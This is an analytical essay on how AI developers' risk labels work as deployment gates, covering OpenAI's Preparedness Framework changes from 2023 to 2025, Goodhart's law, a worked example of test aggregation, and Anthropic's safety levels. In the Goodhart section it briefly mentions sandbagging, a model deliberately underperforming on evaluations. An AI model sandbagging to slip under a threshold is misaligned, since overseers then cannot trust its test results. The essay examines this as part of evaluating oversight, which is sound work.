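# Risk labels as deployment gates for AI models: incentives, interpretation and alternatives

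## What a gate does to a risk label

A risk label is a named level that a developer, rating body or law assigns to a model or product to show how dangerous it could be. The best-known labels in AI are OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (such as ASL-3) and the European Union's category of models with "systemic risk". A gate is a rule that makes release, internal use or further development depend on the label. AI companies usually write their gates into a safety framework, a published document that lists the company's risk labels and the requirements for each.

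Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Lawmakers have borrowed the design. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do. In late 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, with proof of sufficient safeguards required to go past each one.

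A risk label used as a deployment gate records a measurement, triggers a decision and informs the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's 1 September 2026 announcement about its model Astra, used one label for all three. It reported that Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The Critical label also brought stronger safeguards into force, and it informed readers of a public web page, most of whom will never open the test results.

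These jobs have different requirements. A measurement should include a margin of error and change when the evidence changes. A trigger has to be either met or not met. A public statement should leave readers with roughly the belief its author holds, and whether it does depends on how people interpret a word like "high" as well as on what the tests found.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to replace the earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, makes a related complaint about them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says one table of thresholds and required safeguards had to serve as advice to the whole world, a public assessment of risk and a "forcing function" that got the company to build protections quickly. Anthropic's 2026 policy puts the thresholds, the company's own plans and its recommendations to the industry in separate columns. OpenAI, by contrast, had tied its labels more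 closely to decisions a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in the company's operations, and kept two that, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "map to specific operational commitments". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the lower levels had helped people think about how models compare.

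### From threat model to release

OpenAI's framework sets out the steps from a concern about misuse to a release decision. The first is a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause severe harm and how. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask where a model would help, or start from what models do well and consider how someone might misuse those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that good threat modelling usually combines the two approaches.

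The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do to receive a given label. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent would be Critical.

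Testing this directly would mean having novices make weapons, so developers test proxies instead. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, including some on the five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. It sets indicative thresholds for these in advance, which are scores suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower "deep dives" can check the automated results. These include laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

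A risk label depends heavily on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full capability. OpenAI has committed to testing with the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the capability found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

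The scores go into a report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which uses "holistic judgment", not the scores alone, to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can find that it has, find that it has not (a rule-out), or ask for more research. Sometimes the evidence supports neither finding, and the developer applies the label as a precautionary designation because it cannot rule the level out. To someone who reads only the headline, this looks the same as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.

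A High label requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release: refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. A Critical label requires safeguards during development as well. For each path to harm, a Safeguards Report names a countermeasure, records how well it works and estimates the residual risk, which is what remains with safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. As Samadi notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026), leadership may accept the residual risk the group describes, so even a detailed gate depends on human judgment. The public mostly sees the system card, a report of test results and risk labels that the developer publishes with the model. Release is no longer the only checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing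 frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before outsiders can.

Capability labels and residual-risk labels measure different things, though they often use the same words. OpenAI's High describes what a model could do for a determined adversary with the refusals switched off, not how likely harm is while the refusals, monitors and access rules are working. Meta assigns Moderate, High or Critical according to what a model could enable in the proposed deployment, so the same model can receive a different label as a controlled service than as a free download. When a developer rates a model both before and after applying safeguards, the results are called pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings.

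Capability and residual risk can also change independently. If somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, residual risk rises immediately while capability stays the same. A developer that counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what is already available, may call a release acceptable because another company has released something similar. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, none of which crosses a threshold by itself, add up to a large one. Google DeepMind (2025) explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable as part of its assessment, alongside its analysis of what the model can do.

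### The dispute over a rule fixed in advance

The argument for a gate is that it limits motivated reasoning in the weeks before a launch. By then a company has paid for the training run, competitors may be about to release, and an ambiguous test result is easy to read as reassuring. A rule the company published a year earlier leaves less room for that reading. It also gives advance notice of what will be required. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that some protections need long lead times and that decisions may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds. The argument against a gate is that when a label can cost its assigner money or cause delays, the assigner has a reason to shape it. In AI, the company that faces these consequences usually also sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

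Both effects have appeared at Anthropic. Karnofsky says that the gate's public requirement got many busy teams to cooperate, and he believes the company would not otherwise have achieved the resistance to jailbreaks that it did. At the next levels up, the framework implied a pause, nobody had a plausible path to the required protections in time, and he reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account warrants some caution because he was defending a change he had pushed for, though an employee gains little by admitting that his employer's risk assessments were under pressure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons for dropping the pause rule, but they think its absence makes the deployment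 of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

Karnofsky's account suggests that staff will build a required safeguard if they can do it with a year of hard work, but that if they can't, changing the risk label becomes the easier way to get past the gate. A gate need not always push the label down. A company that already has the safeguards running may find it easier to accept a High label than to spend months ruling it out.

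### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A gated label is an unusual target because the developer would mostly prefer to avoid it.

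Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains briefly. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a team drafts basketball players on height alone. Some of the models that score just under a risk threshold do so by luck. In the extremal form, strong pressure to optimize the measure leads to a region where the old correlation no longer holds. A biology quiz that separated weak models from middling ones may show little about models that all get nearly full marks. In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to track. For example, extra training in refusals will lower a model's score on a test that counts a refusal as a failure, while the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. In the adversarial form, someone with a stake in the result games the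 measure. That could be the developer or, in principle, the model. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", intentional underperformance on tests, among the capabilities it studies.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law overstates it a little. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between the true goal and the measure, especially on how common very large discrepancies are. The paper calls the law weak where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong where it harms the goal. Long-tailed distributions, in which extreme discrepancies are less rare, make harm more likely.

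Their analysis concerns a measure that someone keeps pushing further, whereas a gate rewards only being on the right side of a threshold. A model far below the threshold would pass without any distortion of its label, and one far above it would fail anyway. Distortion is therefore likely to be concentrated among models close to the threshold, where an accurate label matters most.

### Six places to shape a label

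Between the threat model and release, a developer can influence a model's risk label through the definition of the threshold, the choice of tests, the elicitation effort, the aggregation rule, the timing and later revisions. There are respectable reasons for making each choice either way, so small biases can add up without anyone acting in bad faith.

Definitions of risk labels rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and on a baseline. Anthropic's initial assessments compare a model with what was possible in 2023, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Microsoft compares a model with what is available now. As public tools improve, a new model adds less to them, so a moving baseline makes a model less likely to receive a high label.

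Companies often leave their choice of tests open until late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the document does not detail the capability evaluations. A company can then choose its tests when it already has a fair idea of how the next model performs. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide thresholds has a related weakness. It favours combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report based on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come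 from the company's internal code.

A tester can lower a model's score just by doing too little elicitation. A clumsy scaffold or a few stray refusals is enough to reduce it, and the score alone doesn't show what a better-equipped tester would have found. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

Developers seldom rely on one test, so they need a rule, written or unwritten, for combining several results into one label. They may apply the label if any result exceeds the threshold, or only if all of them do. OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group decide how to weigh the results.

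The timing of a test matters because more training or a new tool may change the result within a month. OpenAI's framework lists incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" among the cases for testing, but somebody has to suspect such an increase before the full tests can confirm it.

The last step is revision, which all twelve frameworks provide for. Anthropic's 2026 version dropped the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept the more demanding one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical line, although the company had announced in 2025 that it expected to make changes before any model got there. One critic in the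 LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time, and a reply argued that a completely new kind of risk management ought to change dramatically. Both have a point, because companies use revision to fix bad thresholds but can also use it to escape good ones, and an outsider with only the new text often cannot tell which has happened.

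### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the aggregation rule alone can affect a risk label. Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60 on some test. Each run of the test adds independent, normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 5 points, to the model's true score. One model in five has a true score of 62, which is above the threshold, and the rest have a true score of 55.

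A model at 62 scores below 60 if noise lowers its score by more than 2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. The probability of this is 0.345, so it scores above 60 with probability 0.655. A model at 55 scores above 60 only if noise raises its score by more than 5 points, or one standard deviation. The probability of this is 0.159, so it stays below 60 with probability 0.841.

A reader of the label wants to know the reverse: if the label is "below the line", how likely is it that the model is really above? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write *m* for the chance that a model at 62 receives the label "below the line", and *c* for the chance that a model at 55 receives it. Then

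P(really above, given the label "below") = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8*c*)

With one test, *m* is 0.345 and *c* is 0.841. The formula gives 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.673), or about 9%.

If the developer runs three tests and the high label applies only when all three scores exceed 60, a model at 62 gets that label with probability 0.655³, or 0.282, so *m* rises to 0.718. A model at 55 is very unlikely to score above 60 on all three, so *c* is 0.996. The answer becomes 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.797), or about 15%.

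If a single result above 60 triggers the high label, a model avoids that label only if all three of its results are below 60. Then *m* is 0.345³, or 0.041, and *c* is 0.841³, or 0.595. The chance falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.476), about 2%.

| Rule for the high label | Models at 62 that escape it | Models at 55 that receive it | Models labelled "below" that are really above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, above 60 | 34.5% | 15.9% | 9.3% |
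| Three tests, all above 60 | 71.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| Three tests, any one above 60 | 4.1% | 40.5% | 1.7% |

Before any testing, the chance was 20%. Under the all-three rule, a "below the line" label lowers it only to 15%, so a reader learns less from three tests than from one. A company can adopt this rule without writing it down, by repeating the test whenever a score comes out above 60, up to twice, and accepting the first result below the line.

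The any-one rule gives the high label to nearly every model at 62, but also to two in five of the models at 55. About 52% of all models trigger the gate under this rule, compared with only 6% under the all-three rule. If the gate requires months of work on safeguards, a developer will probably prefer the all-three rule, and can sincerely defend it as a protection against false alarms.

If weak elicitation takes 3 points off every score, the chance that a model labelled "below" after a single test is really above rises from 9% to 13%. The assumption that tests err independently is also generous, because real evaluations often share questions, scaffolding or a blind spot. If their errors were perfectly correlated, three tests would provide no more information than one, and every rule in the table would give 9%.

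Whichever rule the developer used, it could write in its system card that the model is below the line. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is really above the line would be 2%, 9% or 15%, depending on the rule, and a reader who does not know the rule cannot tell which figure applies.

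## OpenAI's "medium" rating, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. The framework had four risk labels (low, medium, high and critical), which applied separately to four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which is a model's ability to carry out chains of actions and acquire resources by itself. A model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings.

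OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after mitigation. It would first test the model, including versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse, and then repeat the same tests with the safeguards in place. Deployment depended on the second rating: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." Another rule stopped further development of any model still rated critical after mitigation.

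A model initially rated high could therefore still be released to the public. The framework includes a hypothetical scenario in which a newly trained model is rated high for persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release, tightens security against theft, adds safeguards until the post-mitigation rating falls to medium, gets an outside audit if it can find a qualified auditor, and then releases the model.

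OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was low or medium. A customer who looked up a released model's rating could therefore see only two of the scale's four levels.

The design also had a technical weakness in using one scale for both capability and residual risk. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. Restricting access could reduce the chance of harm, but it doesn't change the model's test scores. If the post-mitigation rating came from running the same tests again, it is hard to see how restricted access could lower it.

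Early readers liked the gate more than the thresholds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, approved of making release depend on test results "in a prespecified way" and hoped that the final version would set lower thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that the document existed but thought it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics, as he wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI called its definitions of medium, high and critical "speculative" and expected to refine them.

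### What medium meant in each category

OpenAI explained the ends of its risk scale in general terms. "Low" meant that a category of risk was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" meant the maximal level of concern. OpenAI gave no such explanation for "medium", so the rating's meaning depends on the definitions for each category.

| Category | Medium (2023) | High (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Speeds up an attacker's key tasks past some threshold, such as a twofold saving of time | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
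| CBRN | Gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that helps existing experts create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
| Persuasion | Matches "typical human-written content", such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Matches "a country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as renting a server, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards a model improving itself |

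Under OpenAI's definition for weapons, a model rated "medium" could help a trained chemist or virologist make something that kills people, by supplying practical laboratory knowledge, the names of suppliers or plans for distribution. OpenAI thought the risk was limited because such people already have considerable expertise and a reputation to lose. That may be right, but few people would guess from the word "medium" that a model could help experts with chemical weapons at all.

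For persuasion it is closer to the reverse, because a model that writes as convincingly as a newspaper columnist doesn't sound very dangerous. OpenAI was worried about how much of this writing a model can produce at almost no cost. For a political campaign or a scam, that would be like hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

Because the overall rating was the highest of the four category ratings, a model that wrote decent opinion pieces and a model that helped weapons experts would both be rated "medium".

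### The tests behind the label

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024 and published its test results on 8 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pre-mitigation rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for everything else, so the overall rating was medium.

GPT-4o's medium rating came from a test of written persuasion. OpenAI measured how much people's opinions on selected political topics changed after they read articles by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in three cases out of twelve. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, this "marginally crossed into medium risk".

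OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice version low risk after testing it on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a human. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later.

These two results fit the framework's definitions loosely. In the card, OpenAI explains both ratings by whether GPT-4o beat a human, but the 2023 definition of medium requires only persuasiveness "comparable" to typical human content. A voice model that is two-thirds to three-quarters as effective as a person could reasonably be rated low or medium. For text, OpenAI took the cautious reading and based the rating on the three comparisons out of twelve that GPT-4o won, although it did not beat the human writing on average. A medium rating required no extra safeguards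 and caused no delay, so OpenAI had no reason to argue for a lower rating in a borderline case. If the same result had fallen between medium and high, the cautious reading would have triggered a deployment gate.

The low ratings had more evidence behind them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of the puzzles at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials for autonomy, it managed some of the steps but never completed a task that required it to replicate itself or acquire resources. METR, working with OpenAI after the text version had gone on sale, found no significant increase in such capabilities over GPT-4.

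The biology rating is more debatable. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. It published the pass rates as a chart and said little about them. A LessWrong commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, interpreted the chart as showing that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users" on these tasks. Under the framework, a "meaningful" boost to experts counted as medium risk. OpenAI didn't explain in the card why this boost fell below that threshold.

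Later models got the same overall rating, but with medium ratings in more categories. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI rated o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, medium for weapons and persuasion. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives pre-mitigation ratings of medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. OpenAI listed medium in all four categories for deep research, an agent that searches the internet and analyses what it finds over many steps, on the web page that introduced the *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025).

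In about six months, OpenAI went from a model that was barely medium in one category to a product that was medium in all four, while the overall rating stayed at medium. The category ratings showed that OpenAI's models were getting closer to the gate, but the overall rating did not, because it used only the highest of the four.

None of these cards shows whether the 2023 rule would have stopped a release. GPT-4o and o3-mini were rated medium before OpenAI applied any safeguards, so they already met the condition for release. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, until then, its models' own limitations had made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The 2023 rule could have forced a hard choice only once a model was rated high, and OpenAI rewrote the rule before announcing a high rating.

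### How news reports put it

OpenAI published the deployment rule that explained its ratings. It printed the rule under the rating scale on the web page for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), did so again for deep research, and restated it in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). Eight news items from the period illustrate how the press paraphrased "medium", but they are a convenience sample and can't show how common each kind of paraphrase was.

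In early coverage, Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) and Dawn (2023) correctly reported that only models scoring medium or below could be deployed. Axios added that OpenAI would score each risk before and after mitigation.

*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misstated both parts of the rule. According to its summary, OpenAI would not release a model that was high or critical before mitigation, or "medium, high, or critical after mitigation". In fact, OpenAI could release a model that was high before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to medium or lower. If GPT-4o was still medium after mitigation, a reader relying on this summary would have concluded eight months later that OpenAI had broken its own rule by releasing it.

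When GPT-4o's ratings came out, some outlets reported the "medium" rating with its context. beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk*, a repost of an article from The Verge, explained that the overall rating was the highest of four category ratings and that the model's writing was not more persuasive than human text overall. Candid.Technology gave similar context and included the qualification that persuasion had only marginally crossed into medium.

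Other coverage changed the rating's meaning. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reported a borderline medium risk of persuasion "particularly in audio", although OpenAI had rated audio low and text medium. It also reported that the rating had prompted additional safety measures before release, but the framework required no additional measures at medium, and OpenAI's card doesn't connect its voice safeguards with the persuasion score. Crowley's *OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) carried the headline "OpenAI's GPT-4o: Unsafe?" and cited the medium rating as the reason for the question. By the time o1 appeared, a subheading in Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*, "Medium is the new Low", instead equated medium with low.

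Those two headlines showed more alarm about the milder finding than about the more serious one, but both are understandable. Crowley read "medium" as a statement about danger, and under OpenAI's definitions the danger was that of a competent opinion writer. Sherwood News treated it as a grade that every new model now received. That was more or less true of the overall rating, but o1's medium covered help with weapons and GPT-4o's had not.

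### The April 2025 rewrite

On 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its model o3, OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable, and that it expected systems to be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm soon. The new version reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and removed the persuasion category. Descriptions of the framework that include four levels or a persuasion category refer to the 2023 version.

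OpenAI said it dropped low and medium because they had no operational role. That was true in practice, even though the old deployment rule named medium. The boundary that mattered was between medium and high, and OpenAI could have written the rule as "not high" without changing any decision. The LessWrong commentary on GPT-4o had observed in August 2024 that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all".

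Mowshowitz accepted most of this, agreeing that every model would be rated at least low, that everyone thought medium models could ship, and that by 2025 any decent model would be medium. He still wanted to keep the lower levels because they helped people compare models, put all the ratings on one chart, and led people to ask how dangerous medium was and what might change that. Elsewhere in the critique, he argued that a developer needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

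The ratings from GPT-4o to deep research support his case, because outsiders could see three categories move from low to medium before anything triggered the gate. They also show its limit. Once a model is rated medium in every category, the scale shows no further increase in risk until a category reaches high. OpenAI still promises to publish its capability evaluations for each category it tracks, and those can show finer differences than the two lower labels did. But they are much harder for non-specialists to compare across models, particularly when the tests change.

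Removing the medium rating also left some capabilities without a label. Meaningful help for experts with known weapons was medium under the 2023 definitions and is now only "below High". OpenAI moved the upper boundary too. In 2023 a model was high if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, and OpenAI reasoned that even a weak novel threat was a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Mowshowitz thought the new biological and chemical definitions made more sense. But High now requires help for novices and Critical requires a highly dangerous agent, so a model that only helped an expert create a weak novel agent would have been high in 2023 and would have no label in 2025.

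### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable" (the harm is immediate or can't feasibly be undone). The company decided that persuasion didn't qualify. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would handle the rest through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

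Mowshowitz agreed that this made sense for ordinary persuasion, but he thought it did not for the top of the old scale, where "critical" meant a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He doubted that a society-level response could deal with such a model. He also questioned the irremediability test, since people who had been persuaded of something might not want it remedied.

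Both arguments have some merit because they concern different levels of the same category. OpenAI's published evidence covered opinion pieces and short conversations, whose effects had mostly vanished within a week, so those harms do look reversible. Mowshowitz was thinking of a capability that no model had yet shown. A framework meant to prepare for future models has some reason to keep a category for that capability. European rules later did so by making harmful manipulation a separate risk category.

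GPT-4o was rated medium only because of persuasion. Since the change removed both the persuasion category and the medium level, the same test result would no longer lead to any risk label. OpenAI also split up model autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, to a list of research topics.

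### High models can ship

The 2023 framework required OpenAI to lower a model's risk rating from high to medium before release. Since 2025, a model that reaches High has kept that rating, and OpenAI may deploy it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, these safeguards include protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI writes in its change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

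Mowshowitz called this "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but concluded that it made little practical difference, because both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had removed the danger. His main objection was that he didn't trust the safeguards to remove it.

Keeping the safeguards out of the rating avoids the question of how restricted access could lower a test score, but it also changes what the public sees. Suppose a model can help novices make a known pathogen, and OpenAI's safeguards make that very difficult in practice. The company would have released it in 2023 with a post-mitigation rating of medium, but in 2025 it would release the same model, with the same safeguards, as High. Somebody comparing the two announcements would think the second product was more dangerous.

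Deciding whether to deploy a model takes more judgment under the new rule. The old threshold, "medium or below", was a level on a published scale, though OpenAI chose the tests and interpreted them, while the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", has no scale. OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks at the same time. In 2023 it wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its ratings and safeguards, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when the company's leadership or board asked. In 2025 it promised outside evaluation of a model if it decided that a deployment warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

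### The clause on rivals

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and so limit how much its own safeguards can help. For example, if anyone can get help with a pathogen from one company's model, strict refusals in another company's model prevent fewer attacks.

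To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

The clause changes what a risk label requires. A model rated High would keep that rating, but its requirements for deployment would be easier to meet, for a reason unrelated to the model.

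Mowshowitz saw some sense in the idea and particularly liked the public acknowledgement. He also wanted OpenAI to name the other company, explain what that company had done, and let a trusted third party judge which was more protective. Otherwise, each could claim the other was reckless.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the simplest race, in which two companies take turns undercutting each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stand at 80 on an imaginary scale and a rival releases a comparable model at 40. OpenAI may drop to 41. The rival could not use an identical clause to go lower, because it is already the less protective of the two. But if a third company releases a comparable model at 20, OpenAI may drop to 21. The least careful developer with a comparable model therefore sets the floor for OpenAI's safeguards, and the only other limit is that OpenAI must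 judge that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased. That judgment gets easier with each careless release, because the release has already raised the level of risk that OpenAI uses for comparison.

### What the 2025 text permits

In September 2025, Coggins and colleagues examined what the new framework commits OpenAI to do. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe the actions an object makes possible for someone. Researchers have recently extended it to policy documents. In the version they used, a document can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

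Coggins and colleagues first compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 groups. They found that the framework contains requests to evaluate some risks in three of the groups and no risks in the other 21. They then classified the provisions that apply to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee by what each provision does. They concluded that the framework does not require the evaluation of any risk, encourages the deployment of models with medium capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

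The last finding is the best supported. The framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision and explicitly allows it to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse a decision, but no provision requires it to. The sentence about filibustering was already in the 2023 version, which had a firmer rule for deployment but left the same people free to decide how to apply it.

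The finding about demands follows largely from the method. If a demand is something nobody can work around, no voluntary company document will contain one, however strict its wording. Coggins and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they describe the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file". Their result is a fair reminder that the gate is not a law, but it doesn't help readers tell a strong voluntary framework from a weak one, and they analysed no other company's framework for comparison.

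They have a good point about the medium level but overstate it. Their evidence that the framework "encourages" the deployment of medium models is the sentence in which OpenAI explains why it removed the level. By their own definitions, "allows" would fit better, since the 2025 document neither recommends nor hinders the release of such models. OpenAI would add that its evaluations had found no model capable of posing severe risks, even without safeguards. That reply is harder to reconcile with the old definition of medium for weapons, which was meaningful help for experts in making a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI had rated o1 and deep research medium in that category. It had considered that risk acceptable since 2023, and while the level existed, it had to say so each time it released such a model.

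## Anthropic's safety levels and the difficulty of ruling a level out

OpenAI's labels describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's best-known label, the AI Safety Level (ASL), describes a set of safeguards. Anthropic keeps a separate list of capability thresholds, and a model that has reached a threshold, or may have, must have the corresponding safeguards. In the first version of the company's safety framework, "ASL" also referred to the models. Anthropic limited the term to safeguards in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but continued to write about "ASL-3 models".

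Each level has a Deployment Standard, which aims to prevent users from misusing the model, and a Security Standard, which aims to prevent theft of the model's weights. A model reaches CBRN-3, the weapons threshold for ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two other thresholds covered AI research and development. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

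The level in a threshold's name didn't always match the level of safeguards it required. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic called the entry-level researcher threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", but if a model reached it, the company had only to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Most readers would expect a threshold with that name to require ASL-4 safeguards.

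### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out that the model needed this level, though it had not concluded that it did. It might return the model to ASL-2, the company's baseline, if further study showed that this was enough. OpenAI later made a similar precautionary designation for GPT-5.3-Codex.

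The most direct evidence came from a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

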